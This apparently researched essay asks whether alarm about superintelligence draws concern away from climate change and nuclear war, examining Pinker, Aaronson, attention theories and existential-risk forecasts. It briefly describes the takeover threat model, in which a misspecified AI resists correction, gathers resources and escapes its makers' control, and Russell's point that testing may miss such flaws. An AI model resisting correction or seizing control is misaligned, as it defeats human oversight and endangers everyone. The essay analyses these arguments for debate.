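# Does alarm about superintelligence crowd out concern about climate change and nuclear war?

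## What the argument claims

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Some researchers regard it as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues lay out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). It is hard to specify exactly what people want a machine to do. A system with a slightly wrong goal would still have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal, so it would tend to resist correction. If it were also much more intelligent than its makers, they probably could not regain control.

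Some critics argue that publicity for superintelligence draws attention away from climate change and nuclear war. This criticism is about the effect of the warnings, so it can be right even if the people who issue them are sincere. Agar and Vilaça (2025) make the academic case in detail in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but fear that people will worry too much about it and too little about the climate. They explain this by applying to threats the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the quality that makes certain individuals seem to have superhuman powers. In their view, Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, has charisma and climate change has very little, much as the Siberian tiger attracts far more concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.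 *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, also lists climate change and nuclear war among the problems that talk of extinction from AI could push aside.

The claim that alarm about superintelligence crowds out concern about climate change and nuclear war is one form of what Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument, that talk of AI existential risk takes attention or resources from more pressing problems. They analyse a form in which the neglected problems are the present harms of AI itself, such as misinformation, biased algorithms and loss of privacy. Evidence about that form does not necessarily apply to climate change or nuclear war, because a story about rogue AI could lead readers to take an interest in AI's other harms, but would less obviously lead them to carbon emissions.

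Set out in steps, the argument about climate change and nuclear war runs as follows.

1. The public can sustain alarm about only one or two future catastrophes at a time.
2. Alarm about superintelligence draws on the same supply as alarm about climate change and nuclear war.
3. Climate change and nuclear war are far more urgent.
4. So publicity for superintelligence does net harm.

Premise 1's claim that alarm is limited would be in doubt if a large new threat appeared and people's concern about older threats held steady. The COVID-19 pandemic was such a threat, and researchers tracked people's worry and attention during it.

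Premise 2 could be false even if the limit is real. Concern about superintelligence might displace something other than concern about climate change and nuclear war, or the same people might worry about all three. A rise in concern about superintelligence with no matching fall in concern about the other two would refute the premise. The evidence on this comes from the experiments that followed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI, counts of news stories from 2021 to 2026, American opinion polls, and the record of donors who fund work on nuclear risk. A 2021 dispute over an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu raises the same question about two sets of worries about AI.

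Premise 3 is a judgement about the dangers themselves. It would fail if superintelligence were about as likely and as near as climate change and nuclear war, or if so few people worked on it that an extra hour of effort achieved more there than on the other two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2018 ranking of dangers is relevant to this premise. Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how probable or how close an unfriendly superintelligence is. They distinguish changes in worry caused by new evidence about a threat from changes caused by anything else, such as a successful film. They conjecture that worry about superintelligence rose for both reasons after ChatGPT appeared. The distinction matters to the critic's case because a sensible public ought to shift its worry towards a danger when new evidence supports doing so.

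The three premises are not enough to establish that alarm about superintelligence does net harm. The harm from lost concern about climate change and nuclear war must also outweigh any good that the warnings about AI do, and the lost concern must be of a kind that would have led to action. Grants to nuclear-risk organisations come closest to a direct test, because cancelled grants can be counted.

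### Theories of limited attention

The psychologist Steven Pinker referred in 2018 to a finite budget of worry, but the idea that public concern is limited goes back at least to the early 1970s. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs asked how long Americans' sudden enthusiasm for the environment would last, and described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists but alarms only some experts and interest groups. In the second, a dramatic event alerts the public, who are frightened but very confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but they also get millions of people to work. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some avoid the subject because it frightens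 them, and others grow bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its second stage, and it draws more attention because it is new. In the fifth, the old problem gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs's account gives critics of superintelligence talk less support than it might seem to. In it, the old issue is already fading for other reasons when the new one arrives, so the new issue picks up attention that the old one was already losing. Agencies and programmes founded during the alarm also almost always survive it, and Downs concluded that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has yet to discover. Parts of the old problem may even become attached to the next one that dominates public attention. Downs was also writing about American domestic problems, such as poverty,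 from which a minority already suffers. His account may not apply to a catastrophe that has not happened, although Jarić and colleagues (2023) describe similarly transient attention to global issues, including climate change.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) place the limit on attention in the venues where problems are discussed, rather than in the public's mood. They call these venues public arenas and give each a finite "carrying capacity", such as a newspaper's column space or a broadcaster's airtime. Problems and their promoters compete to get in, and need sustained drama to stay in. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy: a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number hold some public attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most remain at the margins. A problem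 that loses its celebrity may therefore still have people working on it. That possibility matters for nuclear war, which has had specialists and campaigners for decades.

Communication researchers built the same idea into the study of agenda-setting, which asks how news coverage affects which issues the public considers important. Zhu (1992) states it most strictly in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, which describes agenda-setting as a zero-sum game in which a new issue gets onto the agenda only by taking attention from others. He notes that space for news is limited: an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* carried about eight. New outlets can add space, and Maratea argues in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that blogs did so. But Zhu had already argued that the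 audience's limit is the fundamental one, because more outlets do not give people more time or capacity to take in news.

Zhu reports that when surveys let respondents name as many important issues as they liked, they named four or five at most on average. That is a looser limit than "one or two", although it has to cover the economy, crime and everything else as well as future catastrophes.

Zhu also put the competition into an equation. In simplified form, the change in the share of the public concerned about an issue is

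ΔP = b Σ (M × Q) − c Σ (N × P)

where P is the share already concerned about the issue, M is recent coverage of it, Q is the share concerned about a rival issue, N is recent coverage of that rival, and the sums run over all the rivals. The first term represents recruitment: coverage of the issue wins over people who had been concerned about something else. The second represents defection, as coverage of the rivals draws people away. The constants b and c set the strength of each pull. Zhu estimates the pull separately for each pair of issues, so the model itself does not settle which issues compete.

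He also allows for exceptions, in which two issues may have no effect on each other or may each help the other. One issue may also help another without being helped in return, as when reporters covering a war speculate about the damage to the economy and their audience becomes more concerned about recession. Winson Peng and Zhu later looked for competition, cooperation and coexistence between issues in some 60 years of the American public agenda. Competition prevailed, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a summary from Zhu's own research centre, CCR.

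### Worry, attention and other things that might run short

Most of this theory concerns attention, while critics of superintelligence talk usually speak of worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The finite pool of attention hypothesis is that people who attend more to one threat attend less to others.

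People's attention could be limited without their worry being limited, or the reverse. A woman whose father falls seriously ill may stop reading about the climate for three months, yet she might still tell a pollster that it worries her as much as ever. A man who gives up watching football to follow the news about two threats pays more attention to both, but his dread of the older one may lessen as he comes to fear the newer one.

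Worry and attention are easy to confuse. Agar and Vilaça take the "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber, who applied it to climate change, but the sentence they quote from her in support is about "the amount of attention available to anyone". Limits on attention are fairly plausible, since a day has 24 hours. A fixed quantity of worry is more speculative and needs its own evidence.

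Salience, a notion close to attention, is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how readily people name it as important. It is distinct from how much the issue worries them when somebody asks about it directly. Pollsters often measure salience by asking for the most important problem facing the country. Mueller (1996) observes that this question sets up something of a contest, in which respondents pick one irritant from a huge array. If each person gives one answer, the shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a rise for one issue has to appear as a fall somewhere else. Such a poll would show issues displacing one another even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited.

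Credibility is scarce in a different way from worry and attention. One true warning does not leave less of it for another, but a warning that sounds absurd or proves false may make people less willing to believe the next one, whatever its subject. The claim that talk of superintelligence will discredit scientists in general is therefore separate, and could be right even if worry and attention were unlimited.

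Government budgets and lawmakers' time are also limited in any given year. Zhu treats budget allocations as the best measure of what governments have actually put on their agenda. Philanthropic funding is less fixed, because a new cause can bring in donors who would have given nothing to the old one. Neither funding nor legislative time has to follow the public mood. A foundation's board can abandon a field without most people noticing, and widespread fear may never lead to a grant.

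### Which issue loses

Crowding out means that a rise in concern about one danger causes a fall in concern about another. This happens only if the two concerns are what economists call substitutes, where more of one means less of the other. Concerns can also be complements, where more of one means more of the other, and the same pair can be either. For a couple with one free evening a month, the cinema and a restaurant are substitutes. If the couple get into the habit of eating out before the film, the two become complements, and a cheaper cinema ticket helps the restaurant.

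If total concern is fixed, more concern about one problem must reduce concern about others, but not necessarily about any particular one. Suppose a person has ten units of worry: four for money, three for health, two for climate change and one for nuclear war. Superintelligence now takes one unit. If every older worry shrinks in proportion, climate change drops to 1.8 and nuclear war to 0.9, a combined loss of 0.3, and the other 0.7 comes from money and health. If the whole unit comes from money, climate change and nuclear war lose nothing. They could even gain if money and health together lost more than one unit. Similarly, an extra story about AI in a full news bulletin may replace one about the climate or one about sport. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to specify where the loss falls, because the limit in premise 1 does not determine this.

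Agar and Vilaça distinguish each person's pool of worry from the collective pool, which is the sum over about eight billion people. They point out that people can divide the labour, so a cancer researcher may leave climate change to others. Alarm about superintelligence might therefore draw in people who had no strong concern about any global danger, while the campaigns against warming and nuclear weapons kept all their supporters. National totals can mislead here, and Zhu warns that a pattern in aggregate figures may not exist at the level of individuals. It is also possible to mistake the cause of a trend. Critics credit talk of existential risk with a surge of investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then led to more concern about the risk. Similarly, a fall in concern about the climate during a year of AI headlines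 could have a third cause, such as a recession.

Superintelligence is also linked to nuclear war in a way that it isn't to climate change. In *Terminator 2*, Agar and Vilaça's example of a charismatic threat, Skynet becomes self-aware and launches nuclear missiles at Russia. The film therefore reminds viewers of nuclear war while making them afraid of Skynet.

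## Steven Pinker's finite budget of worry, 2018

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that reason, science and humanism have greatly improved human life. He adapted the chapter on existential threats, almost verbatim, into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. In it, he asks what harm there could be in getting people to think about terrible risks, when the worst result would seem to be a few unnecessary precautions.

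Pinker argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, as when fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He also says humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Climate change and nuclear war are, in his view, unmistakable dangers, and putting them on a list with exotic ones can only "dilute the sense of urgency". He adds that people tend to judge how probable a disaster is by how easily they can picture it, so they may worry about a real hazard no more than about a science-fiction plot. The more disasters they can picture, the more likely they think it is that something terrible will happen. Finally, they may decide that humanity is doomed and stop trying, which Pinker calls the greatest danger of all.

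Only the finite budget of worry is a claim about crowding out in the strict sense. The other mechanisms could operate even if people could worry without limit, and some of them conflict with the idea of a budget.

### Budget, dilution and imagination

Experts' time and money are more clearly limited than anxiety, the third thing in Pinker's budget. A physicist who spends a year on asteroids cannot spend the same year on nuclear weapons, and money is limited at least in the short run. Public alarm draws on anxiety, and Pinker's only support for a limit on anxiety is his remark that you can't worry about everything. That is true, but a person may still be able to worry about a third catastrophe. Researchers who followed people's worries through the COVID-19 pandemic later tested directly whether worry is limited.

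Dilution depends on which dangers are presented together. If a doctor warns a patient about her smoking and then about her horoscope, she may take the smoking less seriously, however much worry she has to spare. An experimenter could test for this by showing some people a list that includes climate change and nuclear war, and others the same list with killer robots added. Pinker cites no such test. The effect could also run the other way, and people might take killer robots more seriously because they are listed with nuclear war.

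The claim about imagination has better support in psychology, where the tendency to judge probability by what comes easily to mind is called the availability bias. But it leads to a different prediction from the claim about a finite budget. Suppose a woman has five units of worry about climate change and five about nuclear war, then hears about superintelligence and finds it just as easy to picture. If her budget is fixed at ten, each danger now gets about 3.3 units, so she worries less about nuclear war than before. If she has no budget, her worry about nuclear war stays at five and her total rises to 15. In both cases she worries equally about all three dangers, so a poll in which she only ranked them could not show whether she has a budget.

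Both claims could be true if one is about belief and the other about feeling. Someone might come to think catastrophe is more likely without becoming more anxious. Pinker makes the two claims within a few sentences of each other and does not explain how they fit together.

The claim about fatalism depends on the claim about imagination. People give up because disaster seems nearly certain, and a longer list of dangers makes them give up only if it raises their overall estimate that something will go wrong. A fatalist might be very worried about the climate and still do nothing about it.

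### The 2013 survey on fatalism

Pinker's evidence for fatalism is a survey by Randle and Eckersley. He reports that among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim and that we therefore have to look after ourselves and those we love. Randle and Eckersley give the full results in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in January and February 2013, through a commercial online panel with quotas for age, sex and region. Respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end in the next 100 years and that humans would be wiped out. About 54 per cent put the chance that our way of life would end at 50 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent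 put the chance of human extinction that high.

Respondents also said how far they agreed with six statements about the future. The table shows the percentage who agreed with five of them, grouped by how likely respondents thought each outcome was.

| Statement | End of our way of life: under 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Human extinction: under 50% | Human extinction: 50% or more |
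|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a better world | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

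Pinker's "majority" is the 52 per cent in the first row. The figure is correct, although the group includes people who gave exactly even odds and so did not think the end of our way of life probable. But 42 per cent of everyone else also agreed, a difference of ten percentage points. The pessimists were also slightly more likely than the others to say that we need to transform our way of life. Respondents could agree with more than one statement, and since 52 and 79 add up to 131, at least 31 per cent of the pessimists must have agreed with both the statement about looking after one's family and the one about transforming our way of life.

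The second row is the closest to the attitude Pinker fears, which he sums up as "Eat, drink and be merry". People who expected our way of life to end were no more likely to share it than anyone else, but those who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to, by 38 per cent to 32. The last row supports him a little more, because both groups of pessimists had slightly less faith in a global movement.

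None of this shows that warnings cause fatalism. Randle and Eckersley surveyed people only once, did not ask what warnings they had heard, and measured agreement with statements, not behavior. Gloomy people may give gloomy answers to every question. Religion is another possible cause. The widest gap in the table is over a final conflict between good and evil, and people who expect that conflict may expect humanity to end in it, whatever scientists say about AI or the climate. Randle and Eckersley suspect that the answers express a general fear about the future more than a considered view of particular risks.

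The survey is also relevant to the idea of a finite budget of worry, although Pinker does not use it that way. Respondents rated their concern about 23 global issues, including climate change and weapons of mass destruction, and 19 personal ones, such as money and health. People who worried more about the world also tended to worry more about their own lives, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If everyone had the same amount of worry, the correlation should be negative. The result does not rule out budgets that differ from person to person, since anxious people may have larger ones and still have to worry less about one danger to worry more about another. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people as a new threat appeared.

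Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, wrote the fullest reply to the chapter, going through it almost paragraph by paragraph. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that fear can be a great motivator. Pinker had quoted a claim that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they grow older. Torres traced this to a report in which 44 per cent of children were worried about the future effects of climate change, and found it encouraging that they took the danger seriously. Torres also says that fear for the future led to a career studying it. This is also weak evidence, since people who make a career of studying catastrophe are those who were not paralysed by fear.

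### False alarms and the Y2K bug

In Pinker's examples of harmful false alarms, people believed a warning and acted on it. Besides the missile gap, he cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Both alarms were about nuclear weapons, which makes them awkward examples for a critic of warnings about superintelligence. If they were a reason to keep quiet about AI, they would be at least as good a reason to keep quiet about nuclear war. They instead support caution about exaggerated claims that a particular enemy is about to strike.

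Pinker's third example is more relevant. The great powers refuse to promise that they will never use nuclear weapons first, partly because they want the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Here a newer fear makes nuclear war more likely by changing policy, and it could do so even if the public worried about nuclear war as much as ever.

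Fear can also turn people against a useful technology. *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat...* (2020) is a debate published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. In it, Pinker said that irrational fear of nuclear power has deprived the world of a large part of the solution to climate change. Russell, a computer scientist, had already argued that the nuclear industry collapsed after the Chernobyl accident because its engineers had paid too little attention to the risks, and that the world could lose the benefits of AI in the same way.

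Pinker uses the Y2K bug to question the credibility of warnings about catastrophe. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so old programs might read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s computer scientists and politicians warned that banks, power plants and aircraft could fail. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing happened. Pinker concludes that the threat was hardly more serious than a street prophet's sandwich board, and he puts annihilation by AI in the same class.

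The obvious reply is that nothing happened because people made the repairs. Torres points out that the *New York Times* article Pinker cites for the episode came with a video by the documentary producer Retro Report, and that both were more balanced than Pinker's account. The video's narrator says the US Senate's final report found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 per cent. The narrator also says most embedded chips did not need fixing.

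If everyone heeds a warning and nothing goes wrong, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was needed. Pinker has better evidence about Y2K, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems. But they may have relied less on old mainframe software, or used programs that their suppliers had already corrected. The comparison suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a large bank could have safely done nothing.

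The damage to credibility does not depend on who is right about this. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the problem, complained in the video that people remembered a lot of noise followed by nothing and concluded that it must have been a hoax. If he is right, even people who give a justified warning can lose some trust when they succeed in preventing the harm. But alarm about superintelligence would weaken concern about other threats in this way only if the loss of trust spread to other subjects, and Pinker offers no evidence that people believed climate scientists less after January 2000. Any loss of trust would probably also come more slowly than it did with Y2K, because most warnings about superintelligence have no set date on which everybody can see whether they came true.

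### Pinker's later statements

Torres and Pinker said little about the budget of worry in the quarrel that followed. Torres objected to the word "exotic" in that passage, arguing that many of the dangers in question come from technologies already in development. In January 2019 Torres attacked the book again in the magazine *Salon*, and Pinker answered in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Much of the email is about quotations. Pinker had introduced fatalism with a line from *The New York Times* saying that any reasonable person should conclude that "humanity is screwed". The line came from a review of a book on nuclear weapons, and Torres thought Pinker's use of it was misleading. Pinker replied that he had borrowed some pithy words and had not attributed his argument to the reviewer. The source still matters for Pinker's case because nuclear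 weapons, one of the unmistakable dangers, prompted the despair.

In the same email, Pinker called the threat from AI "completely hypothetical" and said he did worry about climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism. Those are four large dangers, but under the strictest version of the argument the public can worry about only two.

*Enlightenment Wars* (Pinker, 2019) replied to his critics at greater length. Pinker denied that human progress means we should stop worrying, and said that learning about it makes people more engaged, not complacent. His evidence was a letter from a teacher whom his book had rescued from despair over the news. Like Torres's account of being moved to act by fear, the letter is personal testimony, and together they suggest that people respond to alarming news in different ways.

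Pinker restated the budget claim in the Future of Life Institute debate in June 2020, saying that with so many clever people studying existential risk from AI, "we are misallocating our worry budget and our intellectual resources". His emphasis had shifted from the public's anxiety to experts' brainpower. This version is easier to defend because working hours are limited, but whether it is true depends on what the experts would otherwise do. A computer scientist who gives up AI safety may well go back to building AI. Three months into the COVID-19 pandemic, Pinker also added pandemics to the real risks he said needed urgent attention.

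In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Pinker was still skeptical of existential risk from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his emails with the writer Richard Hanania, which Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Pinker described discussions of the existential threat from AI as cut off from biology, psychology and "real AI", and as long chains of reasoning in which each dubious assumption adds to the uncertainty. He also complained that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, had moved from preventing malaria to dreaming of supercomputers across the galaxy. This criticizes the movement's priorities, but he does not mention a budget of worry in the quoted passage.

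### If AI takeover is not fanciful

Pinker is confident that alarm about superintelligence is wasted because he also thinks an AI takeover is fanciful, for two reasons. First, he argues that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together in humans because of how we evolved, and that a machine people design need not have that desire. Second, he argues that the other common scenario, in which an AI does terrible harm while pursuing a goal we gave it, requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

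In 2019 Pinker also argued that the technology was limited. He wrote that a translation network could not paraphrase sentences or answer questions about them, and that many experts thought such networks had reached their limits. Language models built from multilayer neural networks now routinely paraphrase sentences and answer questions about them, so this part of his case no longer holds. His points about dominance and foolish designers do not depend on it.

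Russell challenged them in the Future of Life Institute debate. Pinker had once listed him among the AI researchers who dismiss the threat, a classification that Torres disputed. Russell said that no serious thinker he knew of expected machines to have an innate will to dominate. The difficulty is specifying what we want. Giving a machine many goals instead of one does not help, because together they still amount to a ranking of possible futures, and people will leave out things they didn't think of, such as the colour of the sky. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever is missing to an extreme if that improves its score on what is included. Testing may not reveal the mistake either. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in its arithmetic.

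Pinker answered that nobody would give such a machine control of the world. He also objected to multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous harm, because that reasoning would oblige us to guard against toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding the gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea.

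Pinker's and Russell's forecasts were surprisingly close. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings, followed by either a solution or strict limits on further development. But that low probability depends on people talking about the danger, so it can't also be a reason for them to stop. Pinker counts the hole in the ozone layer among the problems the world has dealt with, and it would likewise have been a mistake to infer from that success that the warnings had been a waste of worry.

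Pinker also refers to scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities", as if the two were much the same. There is reason to rank a danger low if it is very improbable, but not if nobody knows how probable it is. Torres cites an informal survey of experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Pinker regards such numbers as readouts of subjective confidence. That is a fair objection, but it applies equally to his own impression that the risk from AI is negligible.

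Some of these mechanisms matter less if the risk from superintelligence is real. Warnings about it would no longer dilute concern about other dangers by putting them in absurd company. The imagination effect may do no harm, since people who worry about AI as much as about nuclear war could be right to. Fatalism remains possible, but any serious warning could cause it, including warnings about the climate. If worry is finite, people must still choose where to direct it, but worry that moves from climate change to superintelligence is not simply wasted. Whether the move is a mistake depends on how the dangers compare in size and urgency, a comparison Scott Aaronson discussed in a review of Pinker's book.

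## Scott Aaronson's ranking of dangers and the question of urgency

In his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book but objected to its treatment of AI. He had spent years among people who regard giving AI the right values as humanity's most pressing problem. He strongly disagreed with them, but "only because I think other, more prosaic things are much more imminent threats". Pinker ranks superintelligence low because he finds the danger fanciful, whereas Aaronson ranked it low while accepting that it could be real. His review therefore states premise 3, that climate change and nuclear war are far more urgent, more clearly than Pinker's book does.

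He also answered several of Pinker's reasons for dismissing the danger. Pinker had argued that even a brilliant AI would need chip factories, raw materials and human cooperation to carry out its plans. Aaronson replied that a mammoth could have said much the same about the first humans, who were clever but small, and that in the short term the mammoth would have been right. Pinker also trusted programmers not to build a destructive machine. Aaronson countered that people had built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that an AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code. These replies give reasons to think that superintelligence could eventually be catastrophic, but no estimate of how soon.

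The prosaic dangers in Aaronson's review include a slide back into authoritarian rule, nuclear war, and climate change. He calls even a 0.5 per cent annual chance of nuclear war catastrophically high. Over 80 years, that would add up to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.995^80 ≈ 0.33). He gives no figure for AI, so readers can't tell how far below the others he ranks it.

Neither the review nor any of the more than 200 comments under it argues that alarm about AI draws attention away from climate change and nuclear war. A commenter named Jelmer Renema comes closest, saying that political movements can campaign for only so many things at once, but he offered this as a reason for the left to concentrate on economic inequality. Another commenter compared a nuclear war that kills 80 per cent of humanity with a disaster that ends all life, and concluded that anyone who thinks the second is worse should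 worry about AI. That commenter was arguing about severity, while Aaronson's argument was about timing. Aaronson could rank climate change and nuclear war first without believing that people who warn about AI do any harm.

Pinker prefers to talk about solutions to climate change to avoid spreading fatalism. Aaronson granted that such optimism might be useful but asked how anyone can believe in a placebo they know to be a placebo. A critic who wants experts to play down superintelligence for the sake of the climate faces the same difficulty, because if the experts think the danger is serious, the critic is asking them to mislead people.

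### Aaronson's views since 2018

In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he would spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, after readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on the subject. He cut back his research on quantum computing, so this one career change did not take him away from work on climate change or nuclear disarmament.

That November, in *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson jokingly divided people who worry about AI into Orthodox and Reform branches, and counted himself as Reform. The Orthodox, he wrote, think that a few elite engineers will decide whether humanity survives, and that climate change and wars matter only if they affect those engineers. Reform thinkers believe that AI may threaten civilisation this century, but that other dangers may too, and "it's all tied together". For example, an invasion of Taiwan could change which great power gets the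 most advanced chips. If he is right, preventing a war over Taiwan would also reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that the other dangers are large in absolute terms but small beside AI whose goals differ from ours. The two positions are compatible, because linked dangers can still differ greatly in size.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, Aaronson gave a probability of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century "way higher" than 2 per cent, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change, the collapse of ecosystems or something else. His ranking from 2018 was therefore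 unchanged after the release of ChatGPT, although he was comparing extinction from one cause with a broader class of disasters from several. He also expected AI to have some part in any catastrophe, because it would be part of everything people do. If so, separate percentages for each danger overlap, and adding them up counts some disasters twice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had reversed this ranking in an essay in *TIME*. Aaronson responded to it that spring in *Quips are what I've got*. Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban the development of larger AI systems, enforce the ban with military strikes if needed, and treat it as more important than preventing nuclear war. Adopting this policy could by itself make nuclear war more likely, as in Pinker's example of states that keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

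Aaronson (2024) still called climate change one of humanity's most urgent problems, and wanted AI research to proceed with caution. A year later he was more worried about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his discussion of the book of that title by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he recalls that around 2008 he thought such worries comically premature, given how primitive AI was and "all the other severe crises facing the world". He now wishes he had changed his mind earlier. He is less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, but wants governments to be more careful with AI and citizens to press them if they aren't.

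Paul Topping, a commenter on this post, complained that talk of AI takeover distracts people from the problems AI causes today. Aaronson replied that reasonable people in 2015 would have said the same about the idea that AI would soon write term papers and solve Math Olympiad problems. Another commenter suspected that most people, given the state of the world, would be content with a quick death by AI. Aaronson answered that demoralised people may not bother to deflect an asteroid either, so apparently unrelated dangers can be closely related. He wanted to tackle them one by one, and named climate change, authoritarianism, nuclear war and uncontrolled AI. In his view, success against one danger could raise people's morale for tackling the others. He offered no data for this, but it is a coherent alternative to the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

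### What "urgent" means

Aaronson called other threats more imminent, meaning that they might strike sooner. Urgency also depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much more effort would achieve. For premise 3, a danger is urgent if effort spent on it now does more good than the same effort spent on another danger, or on the same one later. A remote danger can therefore be urgent if there is only a short time in which to prevent it, and an imminent one may not be if nobody can do anything about it.

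Nuclear war needs no new invention and could begin today. The restraints on it weakened in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired without a successor. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Both countries still have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War.

Climate change is already under way. The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature in 2024 at about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to a long-term average, so a single year doesn't breach it, but that average is now close to the limit. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out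 their pledges.

The claim that superintelligence is remote has become very hard to defend. In 2026 an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and Aaronson titled his post about it *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, he had said that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and also that they might not.

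Proving great theorems does not make an AI system better than people in nearly every field, so superintelligence has not arrived, and nobody knows when it will. But while a critic in 2018 could reasonably assume that the world had decades to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons before turning to AI, that assumption now needs an argument. Faster progress also does not show that superintelligence would be hostile. According to *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Pinker was still arguing in 2026 that AI may not be so dangerous.

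In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, over the next hundred years. He gave about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. On these figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as either of the others to cause such a catastrophe. The estimates exclude lesser disasters, such as a nuclear war that killed a billion people but from which civilisation recovered, or severe warming that left hundreds of millions of people poorer or displaced. Ord regarded his numbers as rough. They allow for the possibility that people will respond to the dangers, so they already assume that some warnings will work.

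Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, gave both kinds of estimate. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. They included experts on the particular dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a few months or years. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for the period up to 2100.

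| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

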